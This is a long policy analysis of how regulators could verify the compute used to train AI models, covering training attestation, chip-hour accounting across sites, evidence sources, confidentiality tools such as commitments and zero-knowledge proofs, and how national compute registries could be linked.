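Work from 2026 extends these methods but has not yet made them ready for a registry. In *OVIG* (2026), the company training a model commits to its records, and a verifier can then replay chosen intervals. The method allows for differences caused by the type of hardware rather than by cheating. It doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's state, the running totals that help determine how far each training step moves the weights. It also assumes that a customer publishes the training task and a hired provider may cheat, whereas in a registry the developer who writes the task may be cheating.

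*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype of a simpler system. An engineer submits a training job to a platform, which runs it and issues a signed list of the data, settings and finished model. Anyone can later check that nobody has altered the files. The prototype handles models for tables and images, which are far smaller than frontier language models, and the signature is only as trustworthy as the platform that issued it. A cloud company could probably offer regulators a similar system long before a mutually trusted cluster exists.

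### Accounting for every chip-hour

A developer could pass all these tests on its declared runs and still have trained another model that it never mentioned. To look for such a run, a verifier compares the chip-hours a cluster had with the chip-hours its declared work needed. A site with 10,000 H100s has 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Its accounts might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
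|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 12.00 million | 55.6% |
| Answering customers' queries | 6.20 million | 28.7% |
| Small experiments | 1.40 million | 6.5% |
| Repairs and idle time | 0.92 million | 4.3% |
| Unexplained | 1.08 million | 5.0% |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained 1.08 million chip-hours could perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need more than six times as much, so this site could not have hidden one in the gap. But seven sites with the same gap could together have performed 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a verifier who judged each site separately would miss a run split among them.

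The margins of error therefore have to be added up across sites, including those in other countries. They also have to be added up over time, because one site that left the same gap for seven quarters in a row would have the same capacity to spare. The table shows how quickly the combined margins become a problem.

| Sites with 10,000 H100s each | FLOP that a 5% gap could hide in 90 days | Gap needed to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP |
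|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Below 32% |
| 7 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Below 4.6% |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Below 0.32% |

The verifier has to assume that errors at different sites add up in full, because a developer hiding a run would push every site's error in the same direction. With an error of 1.08 million chip-hours at each of seven sites, the total would be off by about 7.6 million. Honest mistakes would partly cancel out, and if they were random and independent, the typical error in the total would be about 2.9 million. The verifier should also be suspicious if every site's gap is just below the permitted limit.

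For a country with a million H100s, accounting alone is unlikely to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP. The gap would have to stay below a third of one percent, but Meta's training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day while it trained Llama 3. With a 5% gap, a verifier could only rule out runs above about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. They also propose a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the size of the violation the agreement is meant to prevent.

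Spreading a run over many sites weakens such checks, because each site's share is more likely to fall within the margin of error. As a partial remedy, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests restricting how fast data can travel in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the constant exchanges that training needs. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s working alone would take more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would need access to the site but would not have to read any code, which makes this one of the more attractive ideas for clusters that only serve customers.

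### From declared work to chip-hours

The accounts above depend on the verifier knowing how many chip-hours each job should have needed, which is hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill.

One approach is to assume that developers use their chips efficiently. Suppose an honest developer spends the whole quarter on one training run and performs 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the verifier assumes 50%, it will calculate that the run needed only 17.3 million chip-hours, and a fifth of the developer's chip-hours will appear to be missing.

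Underestimating utilisation is the more dangerous mistake. If the verifier assumes 40% and the developer has secretly reached 50%, the developer can finish the declared run in 17.3 million chip-hours and keep 4.3 million for undeclared work, enough for another 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier therefore has to assume the best utilisation anyone could achieve, which will make less efficient developers look as if they are hiding compute. Baker and colleagues suggest giving those developers technical help to improve their efficiency, though a government may not want to improve a rival's AI programme.

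Alternatively, a verifier could estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, memory traffic and temperature. The verifier would also have to decide how many repeated operations to allow.

A verifier could also compare power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. Training and answering queries may look quite different on a power meter. An operator might be able to imitate the pattern of one job while running another, but nobody yet knows how difficult this would be.

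Developers can also pad their accounts with real but pointless work, or by declaring the same work twice. Baker and colleagues would look for near-duplicate jobs, make the developer reproduce intermediate results, and check the code for calculations whose results nobody uses, which seems to them the hardest of the three. In the accounts above, a developer that overstated its work for customers by a tenth would gain another 620,000 chip-hours, or almost 9 × 10^23 FLOP, without increasing the unexplained share.

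### Where the evidence can come from

Baker and colleagues identify six "layers" of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle answer all of the verifier's questions if fully developed. Cloud billing records, which are not one of the six, are among the easiest evidence to get.

| Source | What it shows | Whom the verifier has to trust | Status |
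|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip logs | Which weights, code and data a chip processed | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Limited prototypes |
| Network taps | Data moving between machines or in and out of a site | The makers of the taps, and the developer for decryption keys | Proposed |
| Power sensors | Whether chips were busy and roughly how hard they worked | Whoever makes, installs and reads the sensors | Meters exist, but reliable analysis doesn't |
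| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours per customer | The cloud provider | Exist, but rarely reach regulators |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden runs, false declarations and orders to conceal them | Employees willing to take a risk | Exist in other fields and partly in AI |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Staff not to lie consistently | Exist in other fields |
| National intelligence | Almost anything, including hidden sites | The government that collected it | Exists |

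**On-chip logs** offer the most detail because every other method has to infer from the outside what the chips were doing. Some of the technology is already on sale, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But a verifier has to assume that a state would attack its own chips to falsify the logs, and the technologies that protect against such attacks have a poor record so far. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions. Flaws built into the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

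**Network taps** are separate devices, so engineers can design them for security and fit some to existing clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier could later ask the operator to show that its declared jobs account for exactly that traffic. The design is still schematic. Someone could presumably carry a finished model out on a drive, so inspectors would also have to watch the doors. Taps between individual chips would capture far more data, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips.

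**Power sensors** are the cheapest way to count busy chip-hours, since each server needs only an ordinary electricity meter. Finer measurements would require millions of devices, roughly one per chip. The developer and the verifier would both have to inspect these devices, because the developer might fear that they contain spying hardware and the verifier might fear that someone has altered their readings.

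**Cloud billing records** would give the European Commission a routine second source of information about training runs, which it now lacks. They can also show how the chips were connected, and Erben and colleagues point out that tens of thousands of chips on a fast network are a sign of a large training run. However, the records only set an upper limit on the run's size, and a developer can split its work among several providers. They are also of little use for checking a company such as Google, which owns its cloud.

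The Commission would have trouble making providers hand over these records, because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud providers to confirm their figures, which an honest developer loses little by doing. If most developers took part, the few that refused would attract attention, though refusal alone would not prove anything.

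**Whistleblowers** can reveal what sensors will not measure, such as an instruction to label training as inference. A large AI project often involves hundreds of people. If 200 employees know about a secret run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. A government can also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so the real chance could be much lower.

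Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send staff to a nearby office run by the verifier. Because many employees go, a visit does not mark anyone as an informer. Officials can show an employee the relevant part of a declaration and ask whether it matches what they know. This is useful because employees may not otherwise realise that their employer has lied. The EU AI Act extends the protections of the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, but a cloud engineer in Texas would probably benefit little from them.

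**Interviews** work in the same situations and depend less on courage, since an employee may contradict a colleague without meaning to. Both sides would agree on the permitted questions beforehand to protect trade secrets. Well-rehearsed staff could still lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend work on better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

**National intelligence** can work without the other side's cooperation. But a government may be unable to show others its evidence without exposing the source, and the accused state can say the evidence is invented. Intelligence is often most useful for deciding which site to inspect.

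### Combining them

Baker and colleagues compare a verification system to a chain, because a cheat will exploit whichever question the verifier is worst at answering. A verifier that could check declared runs perfectly but had no compute accounting would still miss a secret run on a declared cluster. Extra effort should go to the weakest link, which for many regulators today is probably compute accounting.

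Several sources of evidence on the same question help most if they are independent. On-chip logs and remote location checks would not be independent if both relied on the same secret key inside the chip. Logs and whistleblower reports would be mostly independent, because an engineer who broke the firmware would still need colleagues to keep quiet about it.

According to Baker and colleagues, developers and states will probably be able to evade the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research advances substantially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise expects most of its methods to need years of work, but adds that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Without waiting for this research, a national regulator could, within months, ask for both estimates of every declared run, compare them with the cloud provider's bill and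 open an office for whistleblowers. The United States and China would find each other's cloud bills much less convincing, because each government could order its own companies to falsify them. They would have to rely more on inspectors, interviews and their own intelligence until somebody builds a cluster that both sides trust.

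## Protecting commercial secrets and what that costs in verification

An inspector who reads a cluster's job logs to check the size of one training run also sees when it ran, how efficiently the developer used the chips and what else was running. Developers will resist reporting if they expect competitors to learn this, and governments will resist if the inspector works for a rival state. But hiding information from competitors or rival states usually also hides some evidence from the verifier.

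### What a rival could learn

| Information | What a rival could infer from it |
|---|---|
| Cluster size | How large a model the owner could train soon, and how many more chips it needs |
| Timing of a run | Roughly when the next model will come out |
| Architecture | What the model costs to run, and which design choices are worth copying |
| Training data | What the model will be good at, and which sources the developer paid for or took without asking |
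| Customers | Whom to approach with a better offer, and which developers are expanding |
| Utilisation | What training really costs the developer, or how much capacity a cloud company has failed to sell |

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of compute use much more sensitive than declarations of ownership. In their scheme, a full declaration of use would include the model weights and training code, which a competitor could use directly. A list of data centres would help a competitor less directly, so chip records need less protection than records of compute use and training runs.

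Some fields reveal more when combined with other information. Suppose a registry publishes that a run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a rival hears that the model has 100 billion active parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the rival can work out that the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rival also knows that the model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token, so it can estimate the developer's profit margin from the developer's prices.

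Utilisation is sensitive because it measures engineering skill. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million at 40% utilisation and $11 million at 50%. A developer stuck at 40% would want to know that a competitor has reached 50%.

The law already limits secrecy about customers. Under the BIS remote-access rule, a foreign data centre that won't disclose its customer checks may get no chips.

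### Totals that expose one company

Publishing only totals can still reveal an individual company's figure. Suppose three cloud companies report a combined 900,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them tell each other that they have 350,000 and 250,000. They can subtract both figures from the total and learn that the third has 300,000. If the two figures are already in the companies' annual reports, anyone can do this.

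A custodian can refuse to publish totals for groups below a minimum size. In a group of ten companies, nine would have to share their figures to expose the tenth exactly. But a minimum size doesn't protect a company that holds most of the total. If three companies have 800,000, 80,000 and 20,000 chips, the second can subtract its own figure from the total and conclude that the largest has at most 820,000, which is within 3% of the actual number. Statistical offices therefore often withhold totals dominated by one or two companies as well. AI compute is so concentrated that such a rule would prevent many national totals from being published.

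Changes in a group's total can also reveal one company's figure. If a fourth company joins the group and the total rises from 900,000 to 950,000 that quarter, the newcomer probably has about 50,000.

These rules can make it harder for readers to check a claim. In the earlier example of a suspected run in Norway, the Japanese regulator compared the alleged 9.6 million chip-hours with Norway's total for training. If Norway had only two cloud companies and the minimum for publishing a total was three, the regulator would have no Norwegian total to use. The custodian could publish a figure for all of Scandinavia, but 9.6 million chip-hours would be easier to overlook in it.

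Delaying disclosure protects the timing of runs and product launches, because a six-month-old figure reveals little about next month's model. But the figure then comes too late to stop a run, since 20,000 H100s can complete 10^25 FLOP in 15 days.

Rounding hides the exact figures. If the custodian rounds to the nearest 100,000, a published total of 900,000 could be anything from 850,000 to 950,000, and the two companies in the first example learn only that the third has between 250,000 and 350,000. But other states can no longer detect a discrepancy of 50,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about six days. It is better for the custodian and the home regulator to use exact figures and to round only what others see.

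### Commitments

A declarant can also fix the contents of a record now and show them only if somebody challenges it. The tool for this is a commitment, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint. In its simplest form:

fingerprint = hash(record, random number)

A hash is a calculation that turns any file into a short string. Nobody can practicably run it backwards or find two files that give the same string. A developer would use it like this:

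1. In March it writes its declaration, picks a long random number and sends the custodian only the fingerprint, which the custodian stores with the date.
2. In September another state challenges the run, and the developer gives an inspector the declaration and the random number.
3. The inspector calculates the fingerprint again. If it matches the stored one, the declaration is the same as in March.

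The random number prevents rivals from guessing what the record contains. Suppose the record contains only the number of chips in a run. Without the random number, a rival who obtained the fingerprint could calculate the fingerprint of every number from one to a million, which takes a laptop about a second, and see which matched. A 256-bit random number has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try.

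Many fields in a registry have so few plausible values that a bare fingerprint could reveal them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists facts about a training run that a developer can record and sign, including fingerprints of the data, the code and the type of chip. There are only a few dozen types of AI chip, so anyone could identify the type from a bare fingerprint by trying each one. A developer that commits to each field separately can reveal a run's total FLOP without revealing its architecture.

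A commitment proves that a record is unchanged, not that it is true. If a developer recorded 9 × 10^24 operations in March for a training run that used 1.2 × 10^25, it can reveal the false record in September and the fingerprint will still match. But it can't change the figure after learning what evidence the challenger has. A fingerprint is stronger evidence when the party making the declaration doesn't produce it, as with the network gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

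The main drawback is that the custodian can no longer compare reports routinely. If a developer and its cloud provider both commit to a figure of 9.6 million chip-hours, their fingerprints still differ because their random numbers differ, so a real mismatch would stay hidden until a challenge. Another kind of commitment, the Pedersen commitment, partly solves this because anyone can add or subtract the hidden numbers without seeing them. The two companies could open only the difference between their figures, which is zero if the figures agree. Three cloud companies could likewise prove that their figures add up to 900,000, although two of them together could still work out the third's figure by subtracting their own from the total.

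The rules must also cover a developer that refuses to open a commitment or says it has lost the random number. The simplest rule is to treat either case as a failed check, since an honest developer can easily keep backups.

A fingerprint can't replace the data either, because a verifier needs the original inputs to re-run part of a job. These may include medical records or customers' conversations that the developer has promised not to keep. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer send fingerprints of all its data and the verifier choose a random sample without seeing the data itself. The developer then stores only the data in that sample, which can be fairly small, as with random checks of chips.

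### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a verifier check data without seeing it. The developer and the verifier first read the program that will do the checking, then send it their encrypted data. The hardware decrypts the data only inside a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The program produces a result, such as "pass", and the hardware signs it to confirm that the approved program ran.

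Companies already sell services that run finished models and let customers check what is handling their data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites one from Microsoft Azure, which publishes the model and software versions it has approved so that customers can make this check. Anthropic has published a similar technical approach.

Training is harder to check because the jobs are large. According to Ansari, who relies on an earlier study, the sealed hardware on Nvidia's H100 did not support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. One way round this is to check a small piece at a time. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the sealed hardware loads a few layers of the model from one stage of training and compares them with fingerprints recorded earlier. It then repeats that piece of the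 calculation and fails it if the results differ by more than a set tolerance.

The verifier has to trust the hardware's maker, because a maker that kept a copy of the signing key could sign any result. Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of confidential computing. These systems are little help between the United States and China, since each would suspect the other's chips.

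An honest maker can also make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. One hardware expert told them that security researchers had broken every such module they had got hold of.

Whoever houses the machine can attack it more easily, because they have physical access. A developer may extract the signing key and forge a "pass", while a verifier may extract the model weights. A mutually trusted cluster, which both sides guard, is meant to reduce both risks.

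Even if the hardware works perfectly, the verifier learns only what the sealed program was written to report. An inspector reading ordinary logs might notice an unexplained second job, but a sealed program written to measure the first job would not report it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The developer writes the computation as a very large set of equations, commits to all the numbers in them and answers random challenges. If any equation were false, the developer could almost never answer them correctly.

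These challenges let a verifier check a very large sum without computing it. The sumcheck protocol checks a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. The verifier therefore does little work, but the developer still has to process every term.

Proving a full training step has so far been practical only for small models. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of a model with 10 million parameters, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Frontier models are thousands of times larger and train for many thousands of steps.

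Researchers have produced proofs for larger models by covering only fine-tuning that changes a small added part and keeps most of the weights fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) does this while hiding the original weights, the added part and the training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter proving times, and a laptop could check its final proof in 0.18 seconds.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. The developer can't tune the model to the test because the weights are already fixed. The score could help a regulator judge whether the model is too good to have been trained with only the declared compute, but the proof doesn't show how the developer trained it.

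| System | Model size in parameters | What it proves | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million | One full training step | 882 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | 3 to 13 billion | One fine-tuning step that changes a small added part | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Not given | One fine-tuning step of the same kind | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 13 billion | The finished model's score on an auditor's texts | 41 to 131 seconds |

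These times come from different hardware and settings, so they don't show which system is fastest. Liang and colleagues estimated theirs by adding up the results of separate tests of the model's main operations on artificial inputs.

Xia and colleagues put the computation needed to prove a fine-tuning step at about 1,000 times that of the step itself. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s. If the same ratio held for full training, which is probably optimistic, proving the run would take 7 billion chip-hours, or about 40 years on 20,000 chips. Proving a random 1% of the run would cost around $140 million, ten times as much as the whole run, while repeating that 1% would cost about $140,000.

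Memory is another limit. In Xia and colleagues' tests, one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than the 40-gigabyte version of Nvidia's A100 has. The step took 327 seconds on the 80-gigabyte version.

Proofs about the records themselves take far less computation. A developer can use an ordinary computer to prove, in well under a second, that the total in its commitment is below 10^25 without revealing it. But the proof doesn't show that the developer wrote down the right number.

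*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers auditors' questions about either. A regulator could ask, for example, whether the data contained certain virus genomes. However, none of these proofs can show that the developer didn't train a second model elsewhere.

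### Confidentiality laws

A national regulator can read the records directly, with penalties if it leaks them. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article does not excuse developers from handing over their files.

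The duty to delete old records could weaken compute accounting, because a regulator needs those records to add up small gaps from several quarters. The law should therefore list long-term comparison among the purposes for which the regulator keeps them.

Freedom-of-information laws also exempt business secrets. In the United States, Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies give the government. The Supreme Court read it broadly in 2019, in a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much each shop earned from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Cluster sizes would often meet that test. In the EU, officials can refuse to release documents if doing so would harm commercial interests, unless there is an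 overriding public interest in releasing them.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. This seems a good model for a registry's public entries, because readers can at least see that something is missing.

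Confidentiality laws mostly prevent journalists, researchers and competitors from checking the regulator's work, and do little to limit the regulator's own checks. They don't stop hackers, and how far a foreign government's promise of secrecy can be trusted depends on its willingness to punish officials who leak. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that ensures adequate protection.

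### What chemical weapons inspectors may see

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can combine inspections with business secrecy. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, whose owners worry about their formulas and production methods. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex requires the inspecting organisation to request only the information it needs. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Staff who leak secrets can be punished, but the organisation isn't liable, so a company that loses a secret may get no compensation.

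When one state challenges another, the convention provides for "managed access". The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may have samples tested only for listed chemicals, which keeps a plant's other products secret. It may let inspectors into only some of the buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which. If it keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing forbidden is happening there.

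A data centre operator might cover other customers' racks and let inspectors ask only whether a job exceeded the threshold. At a site with 20,000 H100s in 200 rows, a secret run of 10^25 FLOP might occupy 3,250 chips for 90 days, or about 32 full rows. Inspectors who may examine any 20 rows would have about a 97% chance of including at least one that took part. If a smaller violation used a single row, the chance would be only 10%. Limiting access in this way does little to weaken verification when inspectors are looking for large runs.

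States have also insisted on their own limits. The US Senate made it a condition of ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention that no samples collected in the United States would go to foreign laboratories, so other states have to accept tests done on American soil. The convention's rules for challenge inspections are also unproven, since no state requested one in its first 25 years.

### How much assurance secrecy costs

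Baker and colleagues are optimistic that states could eventually check each other's large AI projects without exposing models, data or code. They found a plausible way to deal with every implementation problem they identified. They argue partly that a check can release very little information. A "pass" or "fail" is a single bit, so 1,000 checks release 125 bytes, whereas the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes.

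A few bits of information can still reveal a small secret, such as the number of chips in a cluster. Someone who can ask whether the cluster has more than 500,000 chips, and then keep halving the range, can find any number up to a million in 20 yes-or-no questions. The two sides therefore have to agree beforehand on the questions as well as the length of the answers.

Ansari stresses that the technology is immature. He considers on-site inspection usable now, but says that attack-resistant sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs of training still need research. He cites an estimate that monitoring features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, so they would be widespread between 2032 and 2035 if work began in 2027. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty doesn't depend on these features and gives the American and Chinese governments everything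 that either one declares.

Ansari also argues that hardware only has to show signs of tampering, as IAEA seals do, not withstand every attack. That is reasonable for preventing forged results, because inspectors can reject anything from a machine with a broken seal. It is not enough to protect model weights, because a thief will already have copied them by the time anyone notices the broken seal.

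Baker and colleagues also expect today's versions of the technology to be vulnerable, so the disagreement is less about the technology than about what to do before it is ready. The answer should depend on what an agreement limits. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors mostly need chip-hours, job logs and power readings. If these leak, a developer may lose a few months' lead, which seems acceptable in exchange for a working agreement. To enforce a ban on certain training methods, inspectors need access to code, so secrecy makes it much harder for them to confirm compliance. In both cases, weights and training data should stay at the developer's site or in a cluster that both sides guard.

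| Protection | What it hides | Check it rules out | Check that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | One company's share of a total | Comparing a suspicion with the total for a small country | Comparison by the custodian |
| Delay | Timing of runs and launches | Stopping a run on the basis of published figures | Finding a discrepancy afterwards |
| Rounding | Exact capacity | Noticing gaps smaller than the rounding | Noticing large gaps |
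| Commitment | The whole record until a challenge | Routine matching of two reports, unless the commitments allow subtraction | Proof that nobody changed the record |
| Confidential computing | Weights, data and code | Any question not written into the program | Agreed tests, if the hardware's maker is trustworthy |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except the statement proved | Full checks of frontier training runs, because of the cost | Small proofs about committed figures |
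| Confidentiality law | Records, from the public and competitors | Outside review of the regulator's work | Full checks by the regulator |
| Managed access | Equipment and papers unrelated to the inspection | A search of the whole site | Random checks that are likely to find a large run |

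## Linking registries with one another

A single registry for the whole world is unlikely, so records will have to cross borders, which makes confidentiality harder to protect. BIS, Nvidia and the European Commission already keep separate records, and Malaysia plans its own disclosure scheme. Even *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes that one body follow every chip, has separate mechanisms for tracing chip sales, tracing who holds the chips afterwards and identifying cloud customers. Somebody will have to combine records that different organisations designed for different purposes.

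### One batch of chips in four records

Suppose TSMC makes the silicon for 4,000 Nvidia B200s in Taiwan. An imaginary Singapore company, Kestrel Compute, buys the chips, puts them in a data centre in Malaysia and rents them to a Canadian developer from April to June. If all four countries had registries, these might contain the following entries:

| Registry | Name in the entry | Quantity | Date or period |
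|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, production | Nvidia | 8,000 dies | January to March |
| Singapore, ownership | Kestrel Compute | 4,000 B200s | 31 March |
| Malaysia, data centres | KC Johor | 144 million TPP | 30 June |
| Canada, compute use | The developer | 8.7 million chip-hours | April to June |

All four entries are correct. Taiwan's figure is twice Singapore's because each B200 contains two dies, and KC Johor is Kestrel's Malaysian subsidiary. But nobody could tell from the entries alone that they describe the same chips.

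An international body that added Singapore's stock to Malaysia's would count the same 9,100 H100-equivalents twice, for a total of 18,200. The overcount equals enough capacity to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. It might make the two countries appear to have broken a treaty that limited total capacity.

Kestrel's chips could also go unregistered in both countries if Singapore registers only chips on its own territory and Malaysia registers only those that Malaysian-owned companies hold. A smuggler might choose the two countries for that reason.

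Different reporting dates can cause chips to be counted twice or missed. If Singapore counts its stock at the end of March and Malaysia at the end of June, chips that move from Singapore to Malaysia in May appear in both countries' latest figures, and chips that move the other way appear in neither.

### What a link needs

The most reliable way to avoid double counting is to list each chip individually, under an identifier that never changes. A serial number will do if the entry also has a code for the vendor, since two vendors might use the same number. The packager should record which dies went into each chip. Data centres often track servers instead of chips, so they also need to list the chips in each server and update the list when a technician replaces one.

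Companies need identifiers too, because their names change and subsidiaries often have different names from their parents. Finance already has the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. Kestrel and KC Johor would have different codes, but LEI records can also name a subsidiary's ultimate parent, the company at the top that includes the subsidiary in its accounts. A custodian could use this to connect the two entries. The LEI would not expose a front company that a private individual owns on a chip smuggler's behalf, because it would have no corporate parent, so know-your-customer checks would still be necessary.

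Each training run needs an identification number that the developer and its cloud providers all use in their reports. The rules must specify who issues it, because the reports could not be matched if the developer and a provider each invented their own. The regulator that receives the first notice of a run could issue the number, which should be random so that it reveals nothing about the model. If a developer then rents 4 million chip-hours from one provider, 3 million from another and 2.6 million from a third, a registry's custodian can match the three reports and compare their total of 9.6 million with the developer's declaration.

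Registries should exchange chip models and quantities, and leave the conversion into TPP or H100-equivalents to whoever calculates the total. Stock figures should all refer to the same moment, such as midnight Greenwich time at the end of each quarter.

Finally, registries need a rule for conflicting entries. Suppose Kestrel sells its chips to a Malaysian company, which says they never arrived. Singapore's registry may then list the buyer as the owner while Malaysia's still lists Kestrel. Both registries should mark the chips as disputed, and neither should overwrite the other's entry. Until the two regulators settle the matter, the registries should count the chips once, under the last owner both sides confirmed and in the last country where someone verified their presence.

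### Central database, central index or direct exchange

Financial regulators had a similar problem after the 2008 crisis. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties agree directly instead of trading on an exchange, so regulators had trouble seeing who owed what to whom. In 2009 the G20 leaders agreed that companies should report all of them to databases called trade repositories. By 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, counted 25 repositories in 11 jurisdictions, including some that had not yet opened (FSB 2014), but no single authority could see all the data.

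The FSB's consultation paper *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) compared three ways to combine the records. The last two rows below apply these approaches to compute.

| | Central database | Central index | Direct exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Central body | Local registries | Local registries |
| Who removes duplicates | Central body | Central body | Each authority that requests data |
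| Who hides names where necessary | Central body | Central body | The registry that answers, or its regulator |
| Agreements needed among 11 countries | 11 | 11 | 55 |
| Main drawback for compute | A thief could steal everything at once | A country that leaves takes its records with it | Nobody sees the whole picture |

The FSB concluded that the database and the index were "highly preferable" to direct exchange, although direct exchange was the only option available at the time. One reason is that companies are hard to follow across registries that hide their names. If Singapore replaces "Kestrel" with one code and Malaysia replaces it with another, a reader cannot add up the company's chips across the two registries. A central body can give the company the same code in both.

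In an index of chips, each registry would turn its chip identifiers into fingerprints and send them to the central body with the date of each entry. The registries would make the fingerprints with a shared secret key that the central body did not have, so the central body could not work out the serial numbers. If the same fingerprint arrived from Singapore and Malaysia, the central body would count the chip once and tell both registries about the overlap. Fingerprints for 20 million chips would take only about 640 megabytes. The central body would still learn how many chips each country had declared.

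A central database would suit countries that already trust each other with company data, such as EU members. For the United States and China, an index seems better because each could keep its detailed records at home. They would still need to exchange individual records directly after a formal challenge. None of these designs can supply information missing from the original reports. If a chip moves to a country outside the system, for example, the central body sees a departure with no matching arrival.

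### Why linking trade repositories took so long

The FSB considered it critical to finish three sets of codes: the LEI for companies, a unique transaction identifier for each contract and a product identifier for each type of contract. But it recommended starting work on a global system before the codes were in place, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014).

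Even so, the EU only added the global product identifier to its derivatives reports in 2024, ten years later. It introduced the identifier together with a common file format for all repositories, according to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator. The delay was partly because jurisdictions had set up their repositories first, with different rules and formats, so companies had to change systems they had already built.

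The EU also requires both parties to a derivative to report it, much as Asterisk suggested for developers and data centres. Repositories pair the two reports, then check whether their details match. WatersTechnology's *Less Than Half of Trade Reports Match Under EMIR* gave an early matching rate of 40%. ESMA found that the share of reports without a partner fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to between 10% and 12% at the end of 2025. The matching rate can't be compared directly with ESMA's figures, since two reports can pair up and still disagree about the price. Under the separate EU rules for securities lending and similar deals, 35% of transaction identifiers had no partner at the end of 2024, according to S&P Global (2025).

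The common format almost completely solved the technical problem. According to ESMA, as cited by S&P Global, repositories were rejecting only 0.0047% of files because of their format by February 2025. But a correctly formatted file can still contain an identifier that the other party never used, so the two reports cannot be paired. If 11% of the entries in a registry of 20 million chips were unpaired, 2.2 million chips would lack a second report, and investigators would have trouble picking out the smuggled ones.

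The number of records shouldn't be an obstacle. The EU's repositories hold about 35 million open contracts and receive 53 million new or updated reports a day, more than a world registry of chips would probably need to handle. They also keep both a list of every event and a list of the contracts open at the end of each day. A chip registry could likewise keep one list of transfers and another of stocks.

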